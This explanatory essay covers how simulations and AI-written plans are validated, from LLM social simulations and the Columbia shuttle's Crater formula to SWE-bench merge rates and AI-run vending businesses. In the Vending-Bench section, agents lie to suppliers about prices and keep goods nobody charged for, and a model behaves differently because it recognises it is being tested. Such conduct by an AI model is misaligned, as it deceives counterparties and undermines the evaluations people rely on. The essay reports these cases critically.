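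Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, call this mistake the "Fluency Fallacy". They cite an experiment in which judges talked to a person and a language model and had to pick the person. The judges picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. This shows that the model can write like a person, but it is not evidence that the model makes the same choices as people, for the same reasons. For example, the model could write a convincing explanation from a simulated patient who left the clinic after 40 minutes, and an equally convincing one from a patient who stayed.

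A better test is to compare the simulated answers with human data, including how much people differ. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, reviewed 21 studies. Most had compared their results with real data, but fewer than half had checked the variation between people. Most of those that did found less variation in the simulations than in human populations. In a game where players choose a number, for example, GPT-4 chose 33, 50 and 66 most often, as people do, but chose other numbers much less often than people did.

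Missing variation can ruin a plan even when the average is right. Suppose the clinic's patients will wait 60 minutes on average, but their individual limits are spread evenly between 20 and 100 minutes. After a 40-minute wait, a quarter of them have left. If every simulated patient has a 60-minute limit, nobody has left the simulated clinic by then, and the plan leaves out the people who went home untreated.

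Some simulation results depend on details unrelated to the people being simulated. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers described the same player to the model in plain prose, in a bulleted list or in a table. With GPT-5.2, changing the format alone shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. A researcher who tried only one format could have concluded that players nearly always cooperate or that they rarely do, depending on which one they chose. The same change moved another model's rate by one point. These models now have successors, and the difference between them suggests that researchers need to repeat the test for every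 new model.

Even a high score against human data can mean little. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that simulates groups of people. One of its tests compared simulated social media users with the real users they represented, to see whether the system reproduced each person's support for, opposition to or neutrality towards a movement. For the MeToo movement against sexual harassment, the system was right 96.8% of the time, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was only 0.34 out of 1.

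The two numbers are compatible if nearly everyone in the data held the same view. Suppose 97% of the real users supported the movement. A program that always answered "support" would be right 97% of the time, but its F1 score, averaged equally over the three positions, would be 0.33. A campaign manager would learn nothing from it about the people who disagreed.

Old data are also a problem because the language model's training data may include the outcome. Wu and colleagues warn that removing names and dates from the request may not help, since the model can often identify the event without them. The safest comparison uses events that happened after the training data end.

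SocioVerse2 simulated households answering the monthly survey behind the US consumer confidence index, which measures how people feel about their finances and the economy. Over 75 months up to March 2026, the simulation was more accurate than twelve conventional forecasting methods, but all of those months fall before the model's stated knowledge cutoff, so its training data may have included the results. Over the next three months, its average error was 2.74 points, compared with 3.53 for the best conventional method. This is encouraging, but three months are too few to rule out luck.

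The system's accuracy also depends on mixing each of the language model's forecasts with the previous month's official index. When the researchers removed this step in a separate test, the average error rose from 1.36 to 2.53 points. They had chosen the weight for the old index using data from the first half of 2024, which is part of the 75-month test, so the calibration and test data overlapped slightly.

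Taillandier and colleagues conclude that simulated people are useful in training games and, with some checks, for suggesting hypotheses, but that nothing yet justifies precise forecasts from language models alone. The consumer confidence result fits this view, because survey data and the latest official index kept that simulation close to reality. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests its own simulation of AI companies, customers and regulators with Sargent's scheme, and also presents it as a source of hypotheses, not predictions. For the clinic, simulated patients might suggest a problem nobody had thought of, such as people leaving because they cannot see how long the queue is, but the manager would still have to count how many real patients leave.

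### Whether anyone can validate a model

Oreskes and colleagues argue that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system. By "verify" they mean prove true, which is much harder than checking that a program solves its equations. They accept that mathematicians can prove the purely mathematical parts of a model.

Their argument begins with the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a proof in logic, the premises contain everything that could affect the conclusion. A groundwater model describes an open system, where something outside the model can always affect the result. Nobody can measure how easily water passes through every cubic metre of rock, and drilling enough holes to find out might change the way the water flows. Even the measurements depend on assumptions about the instruments.

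A correct prediction does not prove that a model is true. Two of the model's errors may cancel, or a different model may predict the same thing. Oreskes and colleagues illustrate this with an author who promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A friend who finds the author at home working cannot conclude that it is raining, because the author might have decided to work on a sunny day.

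For example, two models fit the clinic's measured average wait of 35 minutes equally well. The first adds 50 seconds of notes per patient. The second has no notes, and consultations still average ten minutes but vary, with a standard deviation of 8.7 minutes. If arrivals rise from 4.8 to 5.2 an hour, the first predicts an average wait of 83 minutes and the second 57. The manager could choose between them by timing a few dozen consultations, but a third model might fit those data too.

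Oreskes and colleagues conclude that observations can only *confirm* a model, meaning make it more probable. Confirmation grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. They would prefer people to say how well a model performed against particular data, because words such as "validated" encourage modellers to claim success and discourage others from looking further.

Many modellers accept the logic but reject the conclusion, because by "validation" they mean enough accuracy for a stated purpose, not proof of truth. The clinic manager needs only predicted waits within ten minutes of the real ones on ordinary weekday mornings. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, describes the disagreement in ecology, where some authors called validation essential, others called it impossible, and others thought a model could only be invalidated. *Algorithm for Model Validation* proposes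 a way around the last objection, in which each comparison with an experiment raises or lowers trust in a model by an amount that depends on the result and on how much that experiment matters.

Oreskes and colleagues had anticipated the argument that a model should be judged by its purpose. They discuss a plan for assessing a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which required only that models be "adequate" for showing compliance with regulations. That requirement assumes the regulations themselves are adequate. They also point out that modellers may relax a standard when their model cannot meet it, and ask who decides what is acceptable.

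This is a good reason to fix the acceptable error before the comparison, and to let the people who will bear the consequences help choose it. It is a weaker reason to give up validation in the engineers' sense, because Oreskes and colleagues want modellers to show how closely a model corresponds to the world and where that correspondence ends, which careful validation does. Their objection is strongest when nobody can wait to see whether a prediction comes true, as with a nuclear waste store. It applies less to the clinic, which can check its predictions every week.

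Wording still matters to a reader who sees only the final report. Instead of calling the simulation "validated", the manager could write that its average waits were within eight minutes of the recorded ones on 40 weekday mornings, with four to five arrivals an hour. Anyone planning for a flu week with seven arrivals an hour could then see that nobody had tested the simulation at that rate.

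## Testing whether a model can answer what-if questions

The clinic manager can often forecast next month's waits from last month's records, because conditions will probably stay much the same. A plan is harder to validate than a forecast because it predicts the effect of a change, and the records may not include any morning when somebody made that change.

Both models of the clinic fitted its average wait of 35 minutes. One included 50 seconds of notes after each patient, and the other had consultations of varying length instead. The first model predicts that hiring an assistant to write the notes would cut the average wait to 20 minutes, and the second predicts no change. Both models would fit another year of average waits equally well.

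### A step that never varied

AI systems can now write a simulation program from a description of a process and its records. Before anyone relies on such a program, a platform usually runs a *history check*, which compares the program's results on recorded inputs with the recorded outcomes. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) shows how a program can pass this check and still give wrong answers to what-if questions.

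In one example, every applicant in a loan application process spent exactly one day filling in a form. A language model wrote a program that read each applicant's time from the records, ignored it and used one day for everybody. The program reproduced every recorded outcome in four runs, and the platform accepted it with a perfect score. But when the program was used to work out what would have happened if one applicant had finished the form in one second, its predicted time was a full day too late. The error also spread to other applicants who were waiting for the same workers.

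The validation domain for this input was a single value, one day, so it did not cover questions about any other time. More records of the same kind would not have exposed the fault.

The researchers built a software library called Vouch, which determines separately for each answer whether it should be trusted. A language model first turns the question into a structured change that specifies, for example, which worker is absent and for how long. Ordinary code checks that the worker and the times exist in the document. Vouch then performs the history check and runs metamorphic tests. These work like the tests of optimization models but target the kind of change in the question.

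| Change in the question | What a correct program must do |
|---|---|
| A task takes longer or shorter | If the same task takes an hour longer in another case, that case's results change, and nothing before the task changes |
| More cases take a different route | The first case that should switch routes does so, and nothing before that changes |
| A worker is absent | That worker starts no task during the absence |
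| A worker joins | Nothing changes until the first task that had to wait for such a worker, and that task's case does change |
| A case is removed | Its records disappear, and nothing before its arrival changes |

The first test exposes the loan program, because its results stay the same when another applicant takes an hour longer.

The test of routes works because the documents list the random number that decided each case's route. Suppose 80% of applications go straight to approval, those with numbers below 0.8. An application with the number 0.5 is approved directly, but it must take the other route if a question lowers the share to 30%. Vouch can check this without knowing the answer to the question.

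Vouch trusts an answer only if all of these conditions hold:

- The change is possible according to the document.
- The program exactly reproduces the recorded outcomes of the run in question.
- The program has not already failed a test of the same kind of change to the same target.
- No test fails now.
- At least one test that exercises the changed input has run and passed.

The last condition matters because some tests are easy to pass. In one, Vouch changes an input for a step that never took place. The results should stay the same, so a program that ignored all its inputs would pass.

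### What Vouch caught

The main experiment covered loan applications, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations. Two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, wrote 62 programs on three platforms. Pairing each program with the questions about its process gave 7,056 pairs. The researchers computed the correct answers with separate simulators, which they had checked against independent implementations.

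| Check | Pairs with a trusted answer | Wrong answers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Platform's own check only | 90.0% | 277 (4.4%) |
| History check | 85.1% | 207 |
| Vouch | 80.1% | 5 |

Changes in routing probabilities caused 195 of the 277 wrong answers. These probabilities never varied in the records, so the history check could not test them. For one such question about a loan, all six programs that the Claude models wrote on one platform gave the recorded finishing time of 47,253 seconds, but the correct answer was 207,014 seconds.

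Vouch also declined 430 of the 6,075 correct answers, some of them because of its memory of earlier failures. Testing every question afresh would have caught the same wrong answers and kept 71 more correct ones, but would have required running the programs somewhat more often.

The tests had to match the change in the question. A simpler version of Vouch, without the special tests for routes and workers, still accepted 205 wrong answers. The researchers wrote the tests by hand, one for each kind of change, so the good result may not extend to kinds of change that have no test.

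Almost all of the benefit came from one platform, OTF-Tools, where the history check left 202 wrong answers and Vouch removed all of them. On the second platform, the history check and Vouch each left five wrong answers. The third platform was a coding agent whose programs gave no wrong answers, so any answer Vouch rejected there was correct.

The researchers added one worker to a group and asked the old programs about runs under the new rule. Every program failed the history check on these runs, so Vouch released no answers. Without further checks, the programs answered 93.9% of the questions, and 47.1% of those answers were wrong. A check using Claude Haiku did much better. Haiku read the rules and records and answered each question without a program, and the researchers kept an answer only if Haiku and the program agreed. This kept answers to 47.4% of the questions, including nearly all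 the correct answers available, and none were wrong.

Language models had mixed results as judges of the answers. When Haiku judged 2,028 answers and accepted as many as Vouch did, 1.1% of the accepted answers were wrong, compared with 0.2% for Vouch. Another version of the judge could run the program before deciding, but it did so for only 41.8% of the answers. Sonnet accepted no wrong answers in a sample of 101, but the sample contained at most four wrong answers.

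In this study, a "correct" answer is one that follows the rules in the document. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues did not compare any answer with what happened after a real lender or factory made the change. If real loan officers skip a step when they are busy and the document leaves this out, a program can pass every test and still give the lender wrong answers. The loan and pharmacy records were also synthetic and listed every random number, which a real business would not have.

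### Crater and the space shuttle Columbia

Even when testers vary an input, a plan may need a value far outside the range they tried. During the launch of the space shuttle Columbia on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers had to estimate the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, without a clear picture of the impact.

They used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) traces it to a 1966 equation for tiny meteoroids, which engineers adapted to the tiles between 1979 and 1985. Before this flight, engineers had normally used Crater on launch days to decide whether small pieces of ice were a threat. The foam was far larger than anything in Crater's test data.

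| | Tested or valid range | Values for the foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Thickness | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 feet per second |

The piece's density and speed were within the tested range, but its volume was 400 times the largest tested. In the formula, the depth of damage is proportional to thickness for pieces of the same shape, density and speed, so a six-inch piece should go three times as deep as a two-inch one. Nobody had tested this on such large pieces because nobody had believed that one could hit the shuttle.

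Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium structure to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and because it did not account for a dense, strong layer at the bottom of each tile. The second reason had some physical basis, but the first was valid only if Crater also overestimated the damage from a piece 400 times larger. According to CAIB, Crater's precision outside its tested range was unknown.

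The engineers' slides made the result look more certain than it was. On a slide headed *Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration*, they first reported that Crater had significantly overpredicted penetration of the tile's coating, then warned lower down that foam could cause significant damage once it got through. In their 23 January briefing, *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003) stated that the dense layer would remain even in the worst case. They also noted that nobody had test data for foam hitting the carbon panels on the wing's front edge.

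For those panels, the engineers used a similar formula based on tests with ice. It predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam hitting a panel at 21 degrees. They reasoned that the foam would not break through because it is less dense than ice. Some were uncomfortable with this, but they did no other analysis of the panels.

The engineers had concluded that their limited analysis did not show a danger to the flight. On 24 January, they stressed the uncertainties to the manager who would report their findings. An hour later, he summarised the analysis for senior managers without showing the slides. He mentioned the uncertainty, but the chair, Linda Ham, replied, "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage", and nobody asked a technical question. In effect, the senior managers treated a failure to show danger as evidence of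 safety. They had also decided not to request pictures of the wing from military cameras, which the engineers wanted because they might have shown the actual damage.

Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven crew. According to the board's report, published by Spaceflight Now, the physical cause was a hole that the foam had made in the front edge of the left wing. The accident therefore did not test Crater's prediction for the tiles, and the engineers' most damaging extrapolation was from ice to foam on the panels. The board still found Crater inadequate for judging debris damage.

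A later NASA model for foam hitting tiles is based on more than 800 impact tests and applies to pieces weighing up to 0.4 pounds, according to Tech Briefs. The Columbia foam would have weighed about 1.7 pounds at the size and density in the 2003 analysis, so it would be outside the new model's range too.

The manager can ask for every what-if answer to come with a table like the one for the foam, showing each input's range in the data beside its value in the plan. The table would also supply evidence for the factor on earlier uses in NASA's credibility standard. An AI system could produce it easily, but somebody has to decide in advance what happens when a value falls outside the range. Otherwise people can easily find reasons to trust the answer anyway, as the shuttle engineers did.

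### When people respond to the plan

People may change what they do when a policy changes. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that a model's success in short-term forecasting is therefore no evidence that it can predict the effects of a new policy. Economists now call this the *Lucas critique*.

One of his examples is the link between inflation and output. When the price of bread rises, a baker cannot tell at first whether people want more bread or whether all prices are rising. If the price is higher than the baker expected, the baker bakes more. Suppose people expect 2% inflation, and each extra percentage point raises the country's output by 0.5%. Two formulas then fit the records equally well:

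extra output = 0.5 × (inflation − 2)

extra output = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

In a year with 4% inflation, both formulas give 1% more output. A government that used the first formula might aim for 4% inflation every year and expect output to stay 1% higher permanently. But people would come to expect 4% inflation, and the gain would disappear according to the second formula.

Lucas also examined estimates of how much a tax credit increases companies' investment. These estimates assumed that companies would expect the credit to last, but companies that expect it to end soon have a reason to buy machines while it is available. By his calculation, introducing a credit that is usually absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the estimated effect. In an extreme case, the ratio was about 7. He expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller with more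 realistic delays in investment.

Those figures come from a theoretical model, but a field experiment in Kenya measured a similar problem directly. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, recorded how 1,557 people used their phones and fitted rules that predicted their income, intelligence and phone activity. They then offered people money to use their phones as, for example, a high-income earner would. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the rule, including details such as how much each extra call would add to the payment.

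With the standard rules, the typical prediction error was $4.00 when participants could not see the rule and $4.93 when they could, an increase of 23%. The researchers also tried rules designed to allow for people's reactions. To build them, they paid participants to change one habit at a time and found that text messages were much easier to manipulate than calls, so the new income rule gave less weight to outgoing texts. When participants could see the redesigned rules, the typical error was $4.31.

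Phone habits explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the predictions were poor even before anyone reacted. Even so, the experiment shows how people behave once a rule affects them, which a modeller needs to know and cannot learn from ordinary records. An AI system might propose that the clinic see patients in order of the pain they report. The clinic's existing records can't show how patients would report pain under that rule, because they were made when reporting more pain gained a patient nothing.

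Lucas expected economists to make good estimates of a policy's effects when the policy follows a stable rule that people understand, but he saw little hope of doing so for one-off measures. A clinic manager who changed the appointment rules every month would have the same difficulty, because patients would never settle into habits that the manager could measure.

### When the records mislead about causes

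A fitted model can also fail when nobody reacts to the plan, because two things may go together in the records without one causing the other. Suppose the clinic has one doctor on quiet mornings, with 4 patients an hour, and two on busy mornings, with 10.5 an hour. The standard queue formulas, with consultations of ten minutes on average, give these long-run average waits:

| | One doctor | Two doctors |
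|---|---|---|
| Quiet morning | 20 minutes (in the records) | About 1 minute (never tried) |
| Busy morning | The queue keeps growing (never tried) | 33 minutes (in the records) |

In the records, patients wait 13 minutes longer when two doctors are on duty. A program trained only on the number of doctors and the wait times would predict that hiring a second doctor for quiet mornings would raise the average wait from 20 minutes to 33. The average wait would actually fall to about one minute.

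Adding the number of arrivals to the program would not solve the problem. Busy mornings always had two doctors and quiet mornings always had one, so the data cannot separate the effect of the doctors from the effect of the crowd. A simulation of the queue can separate them because it represents how doctors reduce the wait, but its answer for a quiet morning with two doctors still depends on its assumptions. Checking each input's range separately would not reveal that this combination is missing, since the records include mornings with one doctor and mornings with two, as well as both rates of arrival.

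The online marketplace eBay had this problem with the advertisements it bought beside search results. Many of the people who clicked on an advertisement and then bought something were already planning to buy, so comparing clicks with sales made the advertising look more profitable than it was. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, measured the advertisements' effect in large field experiments at eBay. The true returns were a fraction of the estimates from ordinary records. For searches that included a brand name, the advertisements had no measurable short-term benefit.

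An invented example shows how the two figures can differ so much. A shop spends $5,000 on ads that appear when people search for its name, and 1,000 people click on them and spend $50 each. The shop's records show $50,000 of sales, or $10 for every dollar of advertising. If 980 of those customers would otherwise have clicked on the ordinary link just below, the ads brought in only 20 sales, worth $1,000. The records are the same whether or not the ads caused the sales, so the shop would have to stop advertising for a while, at least in some places, to find out which figure is right.

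## Trying AI-written plans in practice

People can test AI-written plans by carrying them out and measuring the results. In the most informative design, experts judge a set of plans on paper, people carry out the same plans, and experts then judge the results. Any difference between the two judgements comes from something the plans on paper did not reveal.

### The same ideas before and after

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) put ideas for research on language models into practice. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from human researchers and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which were which, and had scored the AI's ideas higher. The new study tested whether the AI's ideas also led to better research.

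The researchers let each participant choose some preferred topics, then assigned an idea from those topics at random. Forty-three people finished a project, 19 with a human idea and 24 with one from the AI. They had three months, and spent 103 hours on average writing the code, running the experiments and describing the results in a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from, with four or five reviewers for each project.

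| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The overall score fell by 0.63 points for the human ideas and 1.98 for the AI's, perhaps because reviewers are harder on a finished paper than on a proposal. If that effect explains the whole human loss and was equal for both groups, about 1.35 points of the AI's loss need another explanation. The AI's ideas lost significantly more than the human ideas on all four measures.

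The evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse than the human ideas is weaker. None of the final differences is statistically significant when each project counts once. Most become significant when each review counts separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent.

People who worked on AI ideas also spent less time on them, an average of 94 hours compared with 113. This probably does not explain the gap, because reviewers gave both groups nearly the same marks for the quality of the code and for following the original idea.

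The reviewers' comments suggest a better explanation. When they read a proposal, they often assumed the method would work and judged how interesting that would be. Once they had results, they could see when a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run or lacked a fair comparison. One AI idea had won praise for its plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers. The person who carried it out replaced the native speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human judges. The people carrying out the ideas made this kind of change to six AI ideas and no human ideas, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

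Reviewers' scores for the ideas on paper also poorly predicted which ones within each group would succeed. The AI's ideas that reviewers had found most exciting tended to be less exciting once someone carried them out.

All the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model, and they came from one AI agent built on a 2024 model. Current models may propose better ideas. The study is stronger evidence about the reviewers than about the quality of AI-written ideas. The reviewers were experts in the subject but could not tell from a proposal how well it would work.

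### Asking a model which plans are sound

If experts find this hard, an AI system might do it instead. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve language models whether the experiment planned in each of 1,099 research proposals could properly test its hypothesis. The proposals came from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and left out the results. The conference's reviewers had rated 641 of the papers sound and 458 unsound.

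The models approved 92% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74% of the unsound ones. When the researchers told them to reject anything not clearly strong, they approved 36% of the sound proposals and only 20% of the unsound ones. The last column of this table follows from those rates and the number of proposals of each kind.

| Filter | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Sound share of the approved proposals |
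|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Average of 12 models, ordinary request | 92% | 74% | 63% |
| Average of 12 models, strict request | 36% | 20% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary request | 75% | 35% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict request | 66% | 28% | 77% |

An average model's approval under the ordinary request hardly changes the odds that a proposal is sound. The best filters do better, but wording that works well for one model can make another useless as a filter. GPT-5.4, for example, rejected every proposal when given the strict request.

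The conference reviewers had seen complete papers, so disappointing results may have lowered some of their soundness ratings. To check, the researchers had machine-learning experts judge 327 of the proposals without seeing any results. The models still approved 65% of the proposals that these experts judged unsound. Newer models may do better, but a team that uses one as a filter should first test it on old proposals whose outcomes are known.

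### Code that passes its tests

Software is a second area where a check on paper can be compared with a result in use. Automatic tests show whether a change to a program works in the cases somebody thought of. The *maintainers*, the people responsible for the program, then decide whether to merge the change. They also care whether it is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code.

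METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, compared automated tests with human review in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects, and its code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed the code that passed and found none of it ready to merge. They estimated that each piece needed another 20 to 30 minutes of human work, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task. The code was therefore useful, but a manager who counted passed tests as finished work would have planned for too few hours.

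For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written changes to their own software. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code by automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of these, so rejections were partly a matter of chance or taste.

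METR allowed for this by dividing the acceptance rate for AI-written changes by the rate for human-written changes already known to be good enough. If maintainers accept 34% of the AI-written changes and 68% of the human-written ones, for example, the adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%. After the adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their code after a maintainer's comments.

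Newer benchmarks try to grade by the maintainer's standard from the start. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to grade code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best in its comparison. The tasks differ from METR's, so the scores do not show how far models have improved since 2025, but even the leading model falls short on about half of FrontierCode's tasks.

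People who use AI for such work can misjudge the results too. In another METR experiment from 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers believed it had saved them 20%. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the work now seemed to go faster with AI. It could not say by how much, because many developers had stopped submitting tasks they were unwilling to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks.

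### Medical advice and the person who asks

Sometimes a plan is good but its user does not benefit. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, led from the University of Oxford, that tested this with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a doctor-written description of a medical problem and imagined having it. They had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

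The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. They also gave the full descriptions directly to the models. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either question.

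Many participants left out important symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations. Participants then often failed to pick that condition out of the suggestions. The success rate fell by roughly 25 percentage points because of what participants told the models, and by roughly another 35 because they missed the relevant condition. A model that asked more questions might reduce the first loss, but not necessarily the second.

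The researchers also tried language models in place of the participants. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results did not predict well how real people would do. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore have missed much of the problem.

Better medical knowledge alone would not have helped these participants much, because the three models, which date from 2024, already named the right conditions nearly every time when given the full description. Newer models have more medical knowledge and may also ask better questions.

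### A year of simulated vending

AI-run businesses provide the longest record of the same kind of plan being tried both in simulation and in practice. Andon Labs, a company that tests whether AI agents can run real businesses, began in 2024 with a simulated vending machine. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by e-mail, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent cannot pay this for more than ten days in a row.

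The company added several difficulties after running real machines. Some suppliers now overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

The table combines the leaderboard from September 2026 with scores from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is an average of five or six runs.

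| Model | Final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The leaderboard lists a margin of about $2,100 either way for Claude Opus 5, so small differences in score mean little. The agents are clearly competent at the task, but according to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best score.

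Some of the money comes from behaviour that might not pay in a real market. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers and kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Real suppliers can share information, refuse further orders or go to court. A plan that makes money in a simulation without these consequences could fail badly in a real market.

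Agents may also behave differently because they know they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on a vending-machine benchmark in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agent recalled details of the paper that describes the benchmark. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also ordered too little to get wholesale prices. Such a low score is weak evidence of how the model would run a real vending machine, where it would have less reason to be suspicious. The same doubt applies to a high score from a model that recognises the test without saying so.

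### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the idea in a real office. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop for Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock and the prices and talked to customers on Slack, the company's messaging service. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

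The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius found unusual products quickly but made poor use of them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold cans of cola for $3 beside a refrigerator where staff could take the same drink for free. The largest single loss came from metal cubes, which had become popular in the office. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold many for less than it had paid.

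Customers also talked Claudius into discounts, including 25% off for Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. If a shop buys a snack for $2.00 and sells it for $2.60, a 25% discount cuts the price to $1.95, so the shop loses five cents on each one. When an employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and said it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

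The second phase went much better. By the end of 2025, Claudius had machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin had become rare, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports. Several things had changed at once:

- Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, replaced the old one.
- The stock list now showed what each item had cost.
- Claudius could compare suppliers' prices in a web browser and collect payment before it placed an order.
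- For every new request, it had to research the price and delivery time before answering.

Anthropic considers the last of these among the most effective. It raised prices and lengthened waiting times, but made both more realistic. Nobody tested the changes separately, however, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. The customers' behavior had also changed, because the staff had begun to tire of asking for deals.

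Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another AI agent, to make it stricter about money, but this seems to have done little good. Discounts fell by about 80% and gifts by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the full price of an item. The manager approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, as reviewers running on the same model often do. Another agent, which had the different job of designing T-shirts and other merchandise, was more successful.

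Claudius remained easy to mislead. It nearly agreed to sell a large quantity of onions for January delivery at a price fixed in advance, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic then let Wall Street Journal journalists, who had a stronger motive to break the system than Anthropic's own staff, try it in their office. The agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites an account of how the reporters got it to give away its whole stock.

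The results from the two offices are consistent. The improved Claudius could do business, and had made money, where people mostly dealt with it in good faith, but not in an office full of people looking for free goods.

### A shop and a café

In April 2026, Andon Labs tried two harder businesses, both with human staff. An agent called Luna, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, opened Andon Market on an expensive shopping street in San Francisco. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the name, the stock, the prices and the staff.

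The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a reporter's visit two weeks after the opening. The reporter found a lot of candles, high prices and no price tags. *When an AI agent opens a new store* puts the shop's early revenue at $2,000. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes a later visit, by which time Luna had spent about $13,000. That reporter thought the shop felt nearly normal but the selection was somehow off. By August, the shop had made sales but no profit.

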